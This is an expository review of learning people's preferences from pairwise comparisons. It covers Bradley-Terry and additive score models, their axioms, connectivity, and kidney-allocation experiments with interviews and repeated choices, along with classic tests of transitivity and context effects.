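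Picking questions helps because each one can halve the range of possible answers. For example, if life-years can take any value, a learner can work out how many of them one dependent is worth by starting with a range of 0 to 16 years. It first asks whether a patient with one dependent beats a patient with none who would gain 8 more years. If so, it tries 12 years next, and if not, it tries 4. Six questions narrow the range to a quarter of a year. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes the general process, in which each answer rules out some of the utility functions that are still possible.

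That paper assumes that every answer is correct. In the halving example, a single wrong answer would permanently exclude the true value. The paper mentions two earlier remedies. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow for a limited number of wrong answers, and Sauré and Vielma (2019) keep a probability distribution over the possible weights and update it after each answer.

A learner that isn't told which of two people gave which answer, as in the work of Auriau and colleagues, has to work out which answers came from the same person. Suppose both people are asked how many life-years would offset the first two years of waiting, and the answers are 2 and 5. They are then asked the same about the next two years, and the answers are 1 and 4. One person may have answered 2 and 1 and the other 5 and 4, or one may have answered 2 and 4 and the other 5 and 1. Each further question doubles the number of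 possible pairings.

The learner can settle this by asking about all four years of waiting at once. If each person values every life-year equally, the answers will be 3 and 9 under the first pairing and 6 and 6 under the second. The two pairings predict the same answers only if both people agreed on one of the earlier questions, and then the pairing doesn't matter. The paper's procedure is similar: it finds the two people's slopes on one segment of a feature with at most two questions, then uses questions that cross into a neighbouring segment to work out which slopes belong together. It needs exact ties, so it doesn't work with ordinary choices between two patients.

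### Questions that also test the axioms

Comparisons that vary only one or two features can estimate an additive score and check whether the person has one. Take four patients who either have dependents or not, would gain either 5 or 15 years, and are otherwise alike. They form six pairs. The interviewee who counts dependents only from ten life-years upwards would give these results, if σ is logistic:

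| Preferred patient | Other patient | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dependents, 5 years | no dependents, 5 years | 0.50 |
| dependents, 15 years | no dependents, 15 years | 0.82 |
| no dependents, 15 years | no dependents, 5 years | 0.73 |
| dependents, 15 years | dependents, 5 years | 0.92 |
| dependents, 15 years | no dependents, 5 years | 0.92 |
| no dependents, 15 years | dependents, 5 years | 0.73 |

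If her choices follow a Bradley-Terry score, the odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. The third row gives odds of 2.72 and the second row 4.48. Their product is 12.2, or a probability of 0.92, which matches the fifth row. The other chains also agree, so a score can reproduce her choices.

If her score is additive as well, the probabilities in the first two rows must be equal, because the two patients in each row differ only in dependents. The probabilities are 0.50 and 0.82, so she violates the repaired axiom from the previous section. With about 16 answers to each question, the standard error of the estimated difference would be half of the difference itself. The check doesn't require the modeller to know σ. Swapping the positions of the two patients in half of the questions would also test complementarity without adding any questions.

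In this small design, the simulated decision-maker who gives one point to whichever patient would gain more life-years would wrongly pass every check, with a bell-curve σ, because two values of life-years make only one step. With a third value, this decision-maker would fail, because the probability is 0.84 in all three comparisons of life-years, which no score allows.

Asking a person the same question 16 times is also awkward, because people remember their answers. The modeller can instead vary the number of drinks and past crimes from question to question, keeping them the same for both patients in each pair. If the axiom holds, these shared values don't affect the answers, so the modeller can pool the answers. The axiom fails if the answers shift with the shared values.

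Random questions are much less useful for such tests because only 10 percent of the 3,240 pairs differ in exactly one feature. The average participant would therefore have answered about 38 such questions, or roughly three for each pair of values of each feature. These answers can help fit an additive score, but they are too few to test directly whether one person's preferences satisfy the axioms.

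### Predicting comparisons nobody has asked about

Once a learner knows the eight steps of an additive score, it can predict all 3,240 comparisons, including those between profiles it has never seen. The advantage grows with the number of features. Ten features with three values each make 59,049 profiles, but an additive score has only 20 unknowns. However, the additive form doesn't help with new values of a feature. Data on patients with up to two dependents don't determine how many points a third would add. A linear score would extrapolate, whereas monotonicity, if more dependents count in a patient's favour, implies only that a third wouldn't reduce the score.

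The eight numbers also fit on four small graphs, which a participant can read and correct. If someone objects that the step from no drinks to two counts for too much, the modeller can reduce that step. This changes the predictions only for pairs of patients on different sides of it. With one context feature, a participant has ten graphs to read, three for each of the other features and one for the context feature.

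Pukdee and colleagues find that two quantities affect how well a Bradley-Terry model predicts new comparisons. The first is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two options. The model orders the options correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the questions asked constrain the answers to other questions. It is the smallest value of a ratio computed for every pair of candidate scoring functions in the class. The numerator is the average, over the questions asked, of the squared difference between the gaps the two functions predict. The denominator is the variance, over the options of interest, of the difference between the two functions' scores.

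If connectivity is zero, two different scores agree on every question in the data, and more answers to those questions won't separate them. Suppose the modeller compares one patient with each of the eight patients who differ from that patient in a single value. These comparisons are enough to determine an additive score completely. For an unrestricted score, the connectivity is zero because the other 72 profiles never appear. Restricting the class of scores can raise connectivity but never lower it, so structure helps a learner in this way as well as by reducing the number of unknowns.

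For the 81 profiles, one can work out the connectivity exactly from their formulas if the modeller draws pairs evenly from those that differ in a given number of features:

| Features that differ | Share of all pairs | Connectivity, additive score | Connectivity, unrestricted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.00 | 1.50 |

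For an additive score, questions that vary all four features have four times the connectivity of questions that vary one, because each answer bears on four steps. But this advantage relies on additivity, which one-feature questions can test, so a modeller could sensibly use some of each. Varying all the features also tends to produce larger gaps, which make the answers less informative. Under a logistic σ, an answer at a gap of 3 carries less than a fifth of the information of an answer at a gap of 0.

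In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues varied which items appeared as losers. Connectivity was nearly 4 when the losers were a broad mix, and below 0.04 when they were almost all very low-scoring or very high-scoring items. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained linear scores on 10,000 comparisons of written responses from each of four public datasets and tested them on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 82 percent, and the two datasets with the highest connectivity did best. But four datasets are few, and training on UltraFeedback had the advantage that the test comparisons came from the same dataset. The reported connectivity values also seem to be on a different scale from the paper's definition. By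 that definition, a dataset should have a connectivity of about 1 with its own test distribution, but the figure for UltraFeedback is 0.0009.

A score can predict most comparisons well and still fail to pick the best of many options. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases the option with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many answers the learner has. This happens when the data barely cover some options, since a lucky win or two can put one of them on top. To address this, they use a pessimistic estimate that lowers the scores of such options. An additive score reduces the problem because a rare profile gets its score from common feature values, but a rare feature value can still cause it.

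### When the structure is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues also prove what Bradley-Terry training finds when no score in the chosen class fits the person. With unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average, over the pairs compared, of KL(true choice probability, predicted probability).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. Training therefore finds the model in the class that is closest to the person's choices, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. This holds for any class of scores, including additive ones.

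The learned values therefore depend on which patients the experimenter happened to show. Suppose a learner fits an additive score to the interviewee's answers, using only questions in which the two patients differ in having dependents or not. Some questions show two patients who would each gain 15 years, and the rest show two who would each gain 5:

| Share of questions with 15 years | Predicted probability for the patient with dependents | Points for dependents |
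|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 1.30 |

Her true probabilities stay at 0.50 and 0.82, but the estimated worth of dependents rises tenfold. A participant who inspects such a model would see a precise number of points for dependents, with no sign that it is an average of two different attitudes.

More data can't fix this. In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues added rock-paper-scissors cycles to choices that fitted a Bradley-Terry model, without changing the closest Bradley-Terry model. They then trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the same target with and without the cycles, but the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 0.028 without the cycles and only to 0.066 with them.

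They also show that the Bradley-Terry form is guaranteed to be right if each data point consists of a winner and a loser that are drawn independently of each other. For example, suppose the three patients A, B and C make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of winners and 20, 30 and 50 percent of losers. Then "A beats B" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 and "B beats A" has probability 0.3 × 0.2, so the odds are 2.5 to 1. The odds of B against C are also 2.5 to 1, and those of A against C are 6.25 to 1, the product of the two. In general, an option's strength is its share among winners divided by its share among losers.

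Conversely, any Bradley-Terry choice probabilities could come from some process with independent winners and losers, but the actual data needn't have come from one. For example, if every question compares A with B, the winner determines the loser, so the two are not independent. A Bradley-Terry model still fits, because it can fit any single probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can meet the condition by design if they use one generator for all the good answers and a separate one for all the bad answers. But the score then measures how much likelier the first generator is than the second to produce an answer, which matches people's preferences only if the generators do. Independence fails badly when someone produces each winner by editing the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues see this as a warning that the Bradley-Terry form may be wrong. The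 condition also doesn't restrict how the score depends on features, so a modeller who meets it may still need an unrestricted score.

### What the axioms add to the form

The savings in unknowns and answers come from modelling preferences as a sum of one-feature functions, whether or not that sum is derived from axioms. Statisticians have fitted such sums since the 1980s, usually for convenience, and they get the same bounds and the same readable graphs.

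With the derivation, a modeller knows which assumptions to check and how many unknowns the model needs when one fails. If someone favours whichever patient appears on the left, complementarity fails, and there are 6,480 unknown probabilities because the order of presentation matters. If order makes no difference but the chain rules, including the one for odds, fail for every σ, there are 3,240 unknown probabilities. If a score exists and only life-years change the effect of other features, 20 unknowns are enough. A modeller who sees only that an additive score predicts poorly doesn't know which of these models to try next.

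A modeller can also use the axioms to decide when to stop adding interactions. If a person satisfies the first three and the repaired fourth, some additive score reproduces all of their choice probabilities, so interactions can't improve the predictions except by fitting noise. Good accuracy alone doesn't show that such a score exists, since the model may only be the closest one for the questions asked. The original wording of the fourth axiom doesn't show it either, because the person who chooses by drawing tickets would pass every check it implies and the learner would still end up with the wrong scores.

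## How well do the derived models predict and explain real decisions?

On real kidney decisions, the model that Cousins and colleagues fit predicts about 90 percent of a person's unseen answers, at most one percentage point more than a linear score does. The case for their model therefore depends mainly on whether it better explains people's reasoning. The evidence on this comes from two separate groups, one that explained a few choices at length and another that made hundreds of choices without giving reasons.

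### The interviews behind the model

Keswani and colleagues held their 20 interviews online between January and July 2024. Participants imagined serving as community members on a hospital committee and explained their reasoning as they chose between the patients in three pairs. The first pair was built around features the participant had called relevant, and the other two were the same for everyone.

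In the third pair, patient A would gain 10 years, has a dependent and has waited longer, while patient B would gain 20 years and has no dependents. Twelve participants chose patient A, but their reasons differed. One thought the positives and negatives cancelled out, so decided by waiting time. Another chose patient A because of the dependent, who could grow up in those ten years. A model that predicts patient A for both participants is correct but doesn't explain why either of them made that choice.

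The derived models can express some of the rules that interviewees described but not others:

| What interviewees did | How many of 20 | Can the derived models express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a threshold or other transformation to a feature | 10 | yes, if it applies to one patient at a time |
| Gave each patient points in hard cases | 4 | yes, if the points don't depend on the other patient |
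| Counted child dependents only if the children or the patient were young | 2 | yes, with a context feature |
| Decided hard cases on one prominent feature | 8 | only if the order of priority is fixed |
| Ignored small differences in a feature | 7 | no |

The last row is a problem because an editing rule transforms each patient's value without using any information about the other patient. A rule of this kind produced the earlier cycle among patients C, D and E.

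Another remark is harder to classify. A participant said they put more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the patients were closer on other features. This could mean their weights change from pair to pair, but someone with fixed weights might say the same thing, since waiting time makes up more of the total difference when the other differences are small.

Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were discussing it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments.

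### Hundreds of choices per person

The choices used to fit the models come from an earlier experiment. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked each person to answer 60 questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Most questions paired random profiles, but six were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order, and two checked attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. Only 17 people in the first study and 29 in the second answered all 600 questions.

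Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated questions and any session in which the person failed an attention check. This left 15 people in Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 in Study Two, with about 330 each. The two papers list different values for some features:

| Feature | Boerstler and colleagues | Cousins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Study One** | | |
| Child dependents | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
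| Decades of life gained | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Past serious crimes | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| **Study Two** | | |
| Elderly dependents | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Years of life gained | 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Years waiting | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 0 to 50 in tens | 0, 1, 2 |
| Obesity | six levels, from underweight up | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

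The range of 1 to 3 for decades of life is probably correct, because some of the repeated questions in the original study include a patient who would gain three decades. In Study Two, Cousins and colleagues may have grouped the values into bands. If so, their models can't detect a threshold inside a band.

### How often people change their answers

The repeated questions show how predictable people are. Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a question as the share of times the person gave their more frequent answer. Average stability was about 99 percent on the three easy questions in each study. In Study Two, it was 86 to 88 percent on the three hard questions, and only 5 of 52 people were perfectly stable on all six.

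The best a model can do on a question is always predict the person's more frequent answer. Across all six repeated questions, this would give an accuracy of 96 percent in Study One and 93 percent in Study Two. These figures slightly overstate the limit, because the more frequent answer is identified only afterwards. For example, someone who answered a question ten times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer 62 percent of the time on average, not 50 percent. The random questions may also be easier or harder to predict than the six repeated ones. Still, a model with 90 percent accuracy could probably improve by only a few percentage points.

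The interviewers took the third pair from this experiment. In Study Two, people chose patient A in 53 percent of answers for that pair, but the average person gave their own more frequent answer 86 percent of the time. The nearly even split therefore comes mostly from disagreement between people, which is a good reason to fit a separate model to each person.

People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores under a linear model fitted to that person. On the hard questions in Study Two, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43. Any difference-of-scores model implies this pattern, although part of it could arise because a person's inconsistent answers pull the fitted scores together. Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that people changed their answers because they rushed. On each hard question in Study Two, people took longer over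 their less frequent answers, such as 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on the third interview pair.

The researchers also fitted a separate random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to each session and compared the predictions across each person's sessions. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 81 percent of all possible questions in Study One and 80 percent in Study Two. For a simulated person who always applied the same rule, the figures were 88 and 89 percent. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change their way of deciding between sessions. But the simulated person also made no random choices, so noise in real people's answers could explain some or all of the difference. This matters for the later experiment, in which Cousins and colleagues fit one model to all of a person's sessions.

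### Fitting the model and its rivals

For each person, Cousins and colleagues trained the models on a random 70 percent of the answers and tested them on the other 30 percent. They repeated this 20 times with different splits. Their own model assigns a number of points to each value of a feature, and these points may depend on one context feature. It is fitted as follows:

1. Set aside 20 percent of the training answers.
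2. Fit the model once with each feature as the context feature.
3. Keep the context feature with the fewest errors on the answers set aside.

Each editing rule had to be monotone, either increasing or decreasing. The penalty for differences between a feature's rules in different contexts was 0.001 times the sum of the squared differences.

The researchers fitted one variant with the logistic σ and the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which they call cross-entropy. They fitted another with hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen patient leads by a set margin and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The hinge variant predicts which patient will be chosen, but not the probability of that choice.

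Two of these choices make the fitted rules harder to interpret. First, the procedure always selects a context feature for a real participant, even if that person's features don't interact. In Study One, it uses about 54 answers to choose the feature, so a single answer changes the measured accuracy by nearly two percentage points, and a feature could easily be selected by chance. Second, the monotone rules can't represent someone who prefers a patient of normal weight to both an underweight and an obese one, even though the original obesity scale starts at underweight.

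The rival model labelled "logistic" in the paper is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear score, while the one labelled "Bradley-Terry" gets its score from a small neural network. Another rival, the drift-diffusion model from psychology, assumes that a person decides once the evidence has built up to a threshold. It also uses people's response times.

Logistic regression is the only competing model that the paper describes as using feature differences. Most of the others receive both patients' features separately and have to learn, from a few hundred answers, that swapping the patients should reverse the choice. This may have put them at a disadvantage. Boerstler and colleagues gave their random forests the differences as well, and reported accuracies of 91 and 89 percent on the two studies, compared with 86 and 85 percent for the random forests of Cousins and colleagues. The two papers also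 kept different participants, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap.

### Accuracy on real and simulated choices

The table gives average accuracy on unseen answers, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived model, cross-entropy loss | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Derived model, hinge loss | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.08) |
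| Logistic regression (linear score) | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Additive model with smooth curves (splines) | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Bradley-Terry with neural-network score | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.06) |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.88 (0.05) | not run |
| Neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Random forest | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.08) |
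| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |

On real choices, the derived model is as accurate as logistic regression in Study One and 0.01 more accurate in Study Two. Each person in Study Two has about 99 test answers, so the difference is about one more correct prediction per person. With 40 people and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of each model's average accuracy is about 0.008. Comparing the two models person by person could measure the difference more precisely, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

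The tie doesn't show that people use linear scores, because when each feature has only three values, a linear score and a threshold usually favour the same patient. If someone counts dependents as "any or none", the linear score is most wrong when one patient has one dependent and the other has two. Only two in nine random questions compare such patients, and in many of those the other features determine the choice. A person can therefore use a threshold, and consider it important, even if including it in the model has little effect on accuracy.

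Accuracy is also a poor test of the axioms, which concern choice probabilities. It measures only whether the model picked the right patient, so a prediction of 51 percent counts the same as one of 99 percent. If someone's true score is a product, as in the earlier example with logarithms, an additive model can get the highest possible accuracy while its probabilities are wrong. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to these data, because a finite list of profiles violates codomain span.

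The comparison with the spline model, the standard way to fit a sum of curves, looks more favourable. The derived model beats the spline model by 0.03 in Study One and 0.06 in Study Two. But the derived model also has a context feature and monotone rules, and the paper doesn't describe how the spline model takes the two patients as input. Cousins and colleagues didn't remove these differences one at a time, so the source of the gain is unknown. They also didn't report how their own model performs on the real data without a context feature, which would have directly tested a plain additive score.

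Cousins and colleagues varied the number of training answers from 10 to 100 and report that the derived model needed fewer answers than its rivals to reach high accuracy, with the clearest gains on simulated choices. The derived model has more parameters than a linear score, so its advantage over logistic regression probably comes from the monotone rules or the penalty.

### Simulated people with known rules

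With simulated decision-makers, the researchers knew the right explanation in advance. They created five with rules based on the interviews, starting with the point-counter described earlier (DM1), and generated 1,000 choices from each:

| | Rule | Can an additive score reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| DM1 | one point for more life-years than the other patient, one for any dependents, one for waiting over six years; then random noise | no |
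| DM2 | any dependents first, then life-years, then waiting time | yes |
| DM3 | adds the number of dependents, the logarithm of life-years rounded down, and a point for waiting at least five years | yes |
| DM4 | logarithm of life-years rounded down first, then dependents, then waiting time | yes |
| DM5 | counts the features that favour each patient | no |

Here "reproduce" means that the patient with the higher score is always chosen and ties are broken at random. For DM1, it would also mean matching the effect of the noise. DM5's rule can lead to cycles, which no score can represent, and DM5 is the only one for whom the derived model didn't beat both logistic regression and a neural network. The researchers fitted these models without a context feature. Rules with thresholds and fixed priorities suit the derived model well, so its lead of 0.04 over logistic regression shows how much it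 can gain when people decide this way.

The curves fitted to DM1 jump between zero and one dependents and after six years of waiting, which matches DM1's rules. Logistic regression fits straight lines, which can't show either jump. But DM1's point for life-years depends on the other patient, so no curve over one patient's life-years can represent it. The fitted model therefore describes two of DM1's three rules correctly and gets the third wrong.

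The derived model's accuracy for DM1 was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.68 for a decision tree. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the noise. If half the patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and no two would gain the same number of years, even someone who knew DM1's exact rule could predict only 80 percent of the choices.

### What the curves show for a real participant

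The paper's detailed example of a real person is P4, a Study One participant who was not interviewed. According to the fitted curves, P4 cares most about dependents and drinking and mostly ignores past crimes. A first dependent matters much more than a second. Decades of life gained matter only for patients without dependents, and some of the curves for life gained and drinking have thresholds that depend on the number of dependents.

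Logistic regression also shows that dependents and drinking matter most and that crimes hardly count, but it can't represent the threshold or the interaction. The decision tree shows both, but it doesn't show that P4 ignores crimes.

This is a richer description, but it is unclear how much of it is true of P4. The derived model's accuracy was 0.78 (standard deviation 0.05), compared with 0.76 (0.04) for logistic regression. Both are far below the study's average of 0.90, so P4 was unusually hard to predict. The interaction should be clearest when neither patient has dependents, but that is true of only about 30 of an average participant's 268 training questions. Refitting the model to different samples of P4's answers would show which parts of the curves persist, but the paper reports this kind of variation only for accuracy.

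### Does it matter how the person decides?

Even a perfect fit would not establish how a person thinks. Boerstler and colleagues' simulated person for Study One goes through the features in order. This person picks the patient with more dependents. If the patients are equal on that, the one who drank less wins, then the one with fewer crimes, and finally the one who would gain more life. Now imagine someone who adds up points instead:

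27 per dependent − 9 per two drinks − 3 per crime + 1 per decade gained

These two people agree on every possible question in the study, because one additional dependent is worth 27 points and the other three features together can make a difference of at most 26. Further down the list, a one-step difference in each feature likewise outweighs all the features below it combined. Pairwise choices among these profiles therefore can't show that one person weighs all four features while the other often looks at only one, and a fitted points system would accurately describe only how the first person decides.

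Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as online recommendations. They argue that kidney allocation is different because there is no correct answer to check a model against, so someone has to understand how the model decides and judge whether that is acceptable. They add that people expect an AI to justify moral decisions as a human would. One interviewee in the earlier study worried that AIs "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently.

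Even when there is no correct answer, we can test an opaque model against the person's later choices. But this test treats every choice as one the person would stand by, even those made on a whim. The interviewee who rejected work hours as a feature and then used them might want to remove that feature from a model of their choices. They could do so if the model had a separate curve for each feature.

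For that purpose, though, the curves only have to show how the model decides, not how the person does. Keswani and colleagues stress that a model can be easy to interpret without being aligned with human decision-making. Matching the person's decision process would matter more for unfamiliar cases. Two processes that produce the same decisions for patients with up to two dependents may produce different ones for a patient with five, and a model of the process the person uses is more likely to predict that decision correctly.

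Some interviewees wanted an AI because it would decide differently from them. Three felt biased towards certain features, as parents might be towards patients with children, and imagined that an AI could be more objective. A model that accurately reproduced their decisions would also reproduce this bias. Others feared that an AI would lack empathy. Of the 20 interviewees, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

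No one has yet tested whether people recognise their own decision-making in the fitted curves. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user study and call for one. Existing data can't answer the question, because the interviewees gave reasons for only three choices each, and the people who made hundreds of choices weren't asked for reasons. Interviews are also an imperfect standard, because many participants mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

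As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the kidney experiment. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reuses the interviews rather than the larger set of choices. It counts signs of indecision in the 60 comparisons that the 20 interviewees made, using five criteria and an AI model to code the transcripts.

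## Do people's comparisons obey the axioms?

A model can correctly predict nine in ten choices between patients even if its axioms are false, so the axioms need to be tested separately. Most of these tests use gambles, snacks or shapes instead of moral dilemmas. They give strong evidence that people's choices depend on more than the difference between the options' scores, mixed evidence on whether people's preferences form cycles (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and little evidence on the axioms about features.

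### Does it matter which option comes first?

Complementarity fails if people have a position bias, such as favouring whichever patient appears on the left. Boerstler and colleagues changed the order of the patients between sessions when they repeated their kidney questions, so their results limit how strong such a bias could be. Suppose that each order came up half the time. If someone picked the same patient 99 percent of the time, which was the average on easy questions, the rates at which they picked that patient in the two orders could differ by at most 2 points, for example 100 percent in one and 98 in the other. On the hard questions in Study Two, the average was about 87 percent, which allows a difference of up to about 26 points.

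Fortunately, this axiom is easy to repair. In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which coming first multiplies an option's odds by a constant. In terms of scores,

H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y) + b),

where x is the option shown first and b is the bias. If b is 0.2, the person in the first kidney example picks patient A with probability 0.65 when A comes first and 0.55 when B does. The average is 0.60, the same as without the bias. An experimenter who shows each pair in random order therefore loses very little. The averaged probabilities satisfy complementarity and still increase with the gap in scores, though σ is no longer exactly logistic.

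### Choosing in circles

Transitivity has attracted far more experiments. The best known is from 1969, when Amos Tversky tried to make people choose in circles. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, describes his five gambles, each of which pays a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
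| c | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| e | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Tversky drew the chances as sectors of a wheel, on which a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but between a and e by the chance of winning. He picked eight of 18 students because they had shown signs of this in a first session, then had them choose between each pair 20 times. Several mostly preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

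Tversky's explanation was that people compare options one feature at a time and only then add up the results. In his additive-difference model, a person prefers x to y exactly when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φ_d(u_d(x_d) − u_d(y_d)) > 0.

Here uᵢ is the value of feature i, and φᵢ is an increasing function that turns a difference in value into a weight, with φᵢ(−t) = −φᵢ(t). If every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum is a difference between two additive scores. Other shapes of φᵢ can produce cycles. Suppose each quarter-dollar counts for 1.5 points, and a gap in the chance of winning counts for the square of the number of steps. Then a beats b by 1.5 to 1, b beats c by the same score, and so on to e, but e beats a by 16 to 6.

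Tversky proved that with three or more smoothly varying features, the model is transitive only when every φᵢ is linear. With two features, transitivity requires only that φ₁ and φ₂ have the same shape apart from a change of unit. A φ that stays at zero for small gaps can describe the interviewees who ignored small differences in a feature, and it produces the earlier cycle among patients C, D and E.

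In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the evidence for cycles. They pointed out that a person might have a transitive ranking at every moment but change it from one moment to the next. For three options, this person's choice probabilities must satisfy

1 ≤ H(x, y) + H(y, z) + H(z, x) ≤ 2,

because any ranking without ties agrees with at least one and at most two of the preferences for x over y, y over z and z over x. The researchers went back to Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with transitive preferences.

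Guo adds that counting cycles is a poor test. Five options form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only 120 of them contain no cycle. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would produce a cycle 88 percent of the time. But when Guo tested a range of theories on each participant separately, the rules that allow cycles did reasonably well, and the best theory varied a lot between people and between sets of gambles. So it is still unclear how often individuals really have cyclic preferences.

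A person's choices can violate the axioms of Cousins and colleagues even if each choice follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a person ranks three patients in the order x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x a third of the time, and z, x, y the rest of the time. This person picks x over y, y over z, and z over x with probability 2/3 each. These probabilities add up to 2, the most that changing rankings allow. No model based on differences between scores can produce them, because x would need a higher score than y, y a higher score than z, and z a higher score than x.

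### Counting the features that favour each patient

Tallying means choosing the option that is better on more features. Cousins and colleagues mention it as one of the heuristics that motivate their work. Their general description of a decision, in which a person first edits the features and then compares the options, allows tallying, but their theorem excludes it.

Three hypothetical patients, F, G and K, have three features each, and a higher level is better. F's levels are (1, 2, 3), G's are (2, 3, 1) and K's are (3, 1, 2).

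| Comparison | Better on feature 1 | Better on feature 2 | Better on feature 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G against F | G | G | F | G |
| K against G | K | G | K | K |
| F against K | K | F | F | F |

A score would need h(G) > h(F), h(K) > h(G) and h(F) > h(K), which is impossible. Allowing for random errors, so that the patient with the higher tally wins 80 percent of the time, doesn't remove the cycle.

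Tallying, or counting the features that favour each patient, is additive when each feature has only two levels. The difference between two patients on a feature is then −1, 0 or 1, so tallying gives the same result as adding up each patient's levels and comparing the totals. With three levels, a two-step advantage still counts as one feature, so tallying is no longer additive.

In the kidney data, a linear model's accuracy would hardly reveal that people were tallying. Of the 85,320 possible groups of three among the 81 profiles in Study One, only 24 form a cycle under tallying. A linear score with equal weights never ranks the loser of the tally higher, but it ties the two patients in 144 of the 2,511 pairs where the tally has a winner. Guessing on those 144 would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points over all 3,240 pairs. The difference between tallying and a linear score can be larger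 for features with more levels, since tallying treats one extra life-year the same as twenty.

It is unclear whether many people tally consistently. In 2008 Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt tested a similar rule for choosing between gambles, in which a person prefers whichever gamble is more likely to give the better result. They presented each of 15 pairs of gambles twice and found that few participants repeated an intransitive pattern. Guo objects that their method for separating errors from preferences requires the researcher to decide how to group the answers, and that different groupings can give different results.

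### Similar options are easier to compare

Some comparisons are harder than others, which is the clearest problem for a model based on a difference of scores. Also in 1969, Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) discusses three of these rectangles. M and R had equal areas but different shapes, and people chose each of them half the time. L was slightly larger than both and closer in shape to M. People picked L over M 85 percent of the time, but L over R only 67 percent.

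If choices depend on a difference of scores, M and R must have the same score, so L should beat each of them equally often. Strong stochastic transitivity, which follows from the first three axioms, would require L to beat R at least 85 percent of the time. A learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to only the two comparisons with L will infer that R has a higher score than M. It will predict that people pick R over M 74 percent of the time, when they actually do so 50 percent of the time.

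The statistician Leonard Savage gave an older example, which He and Natenzon repeat. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. If choices depended only on the difference between the options' scores, a bell that was enough to decide between the bicycles would also be enough to decide between the second bicycle and the pony.

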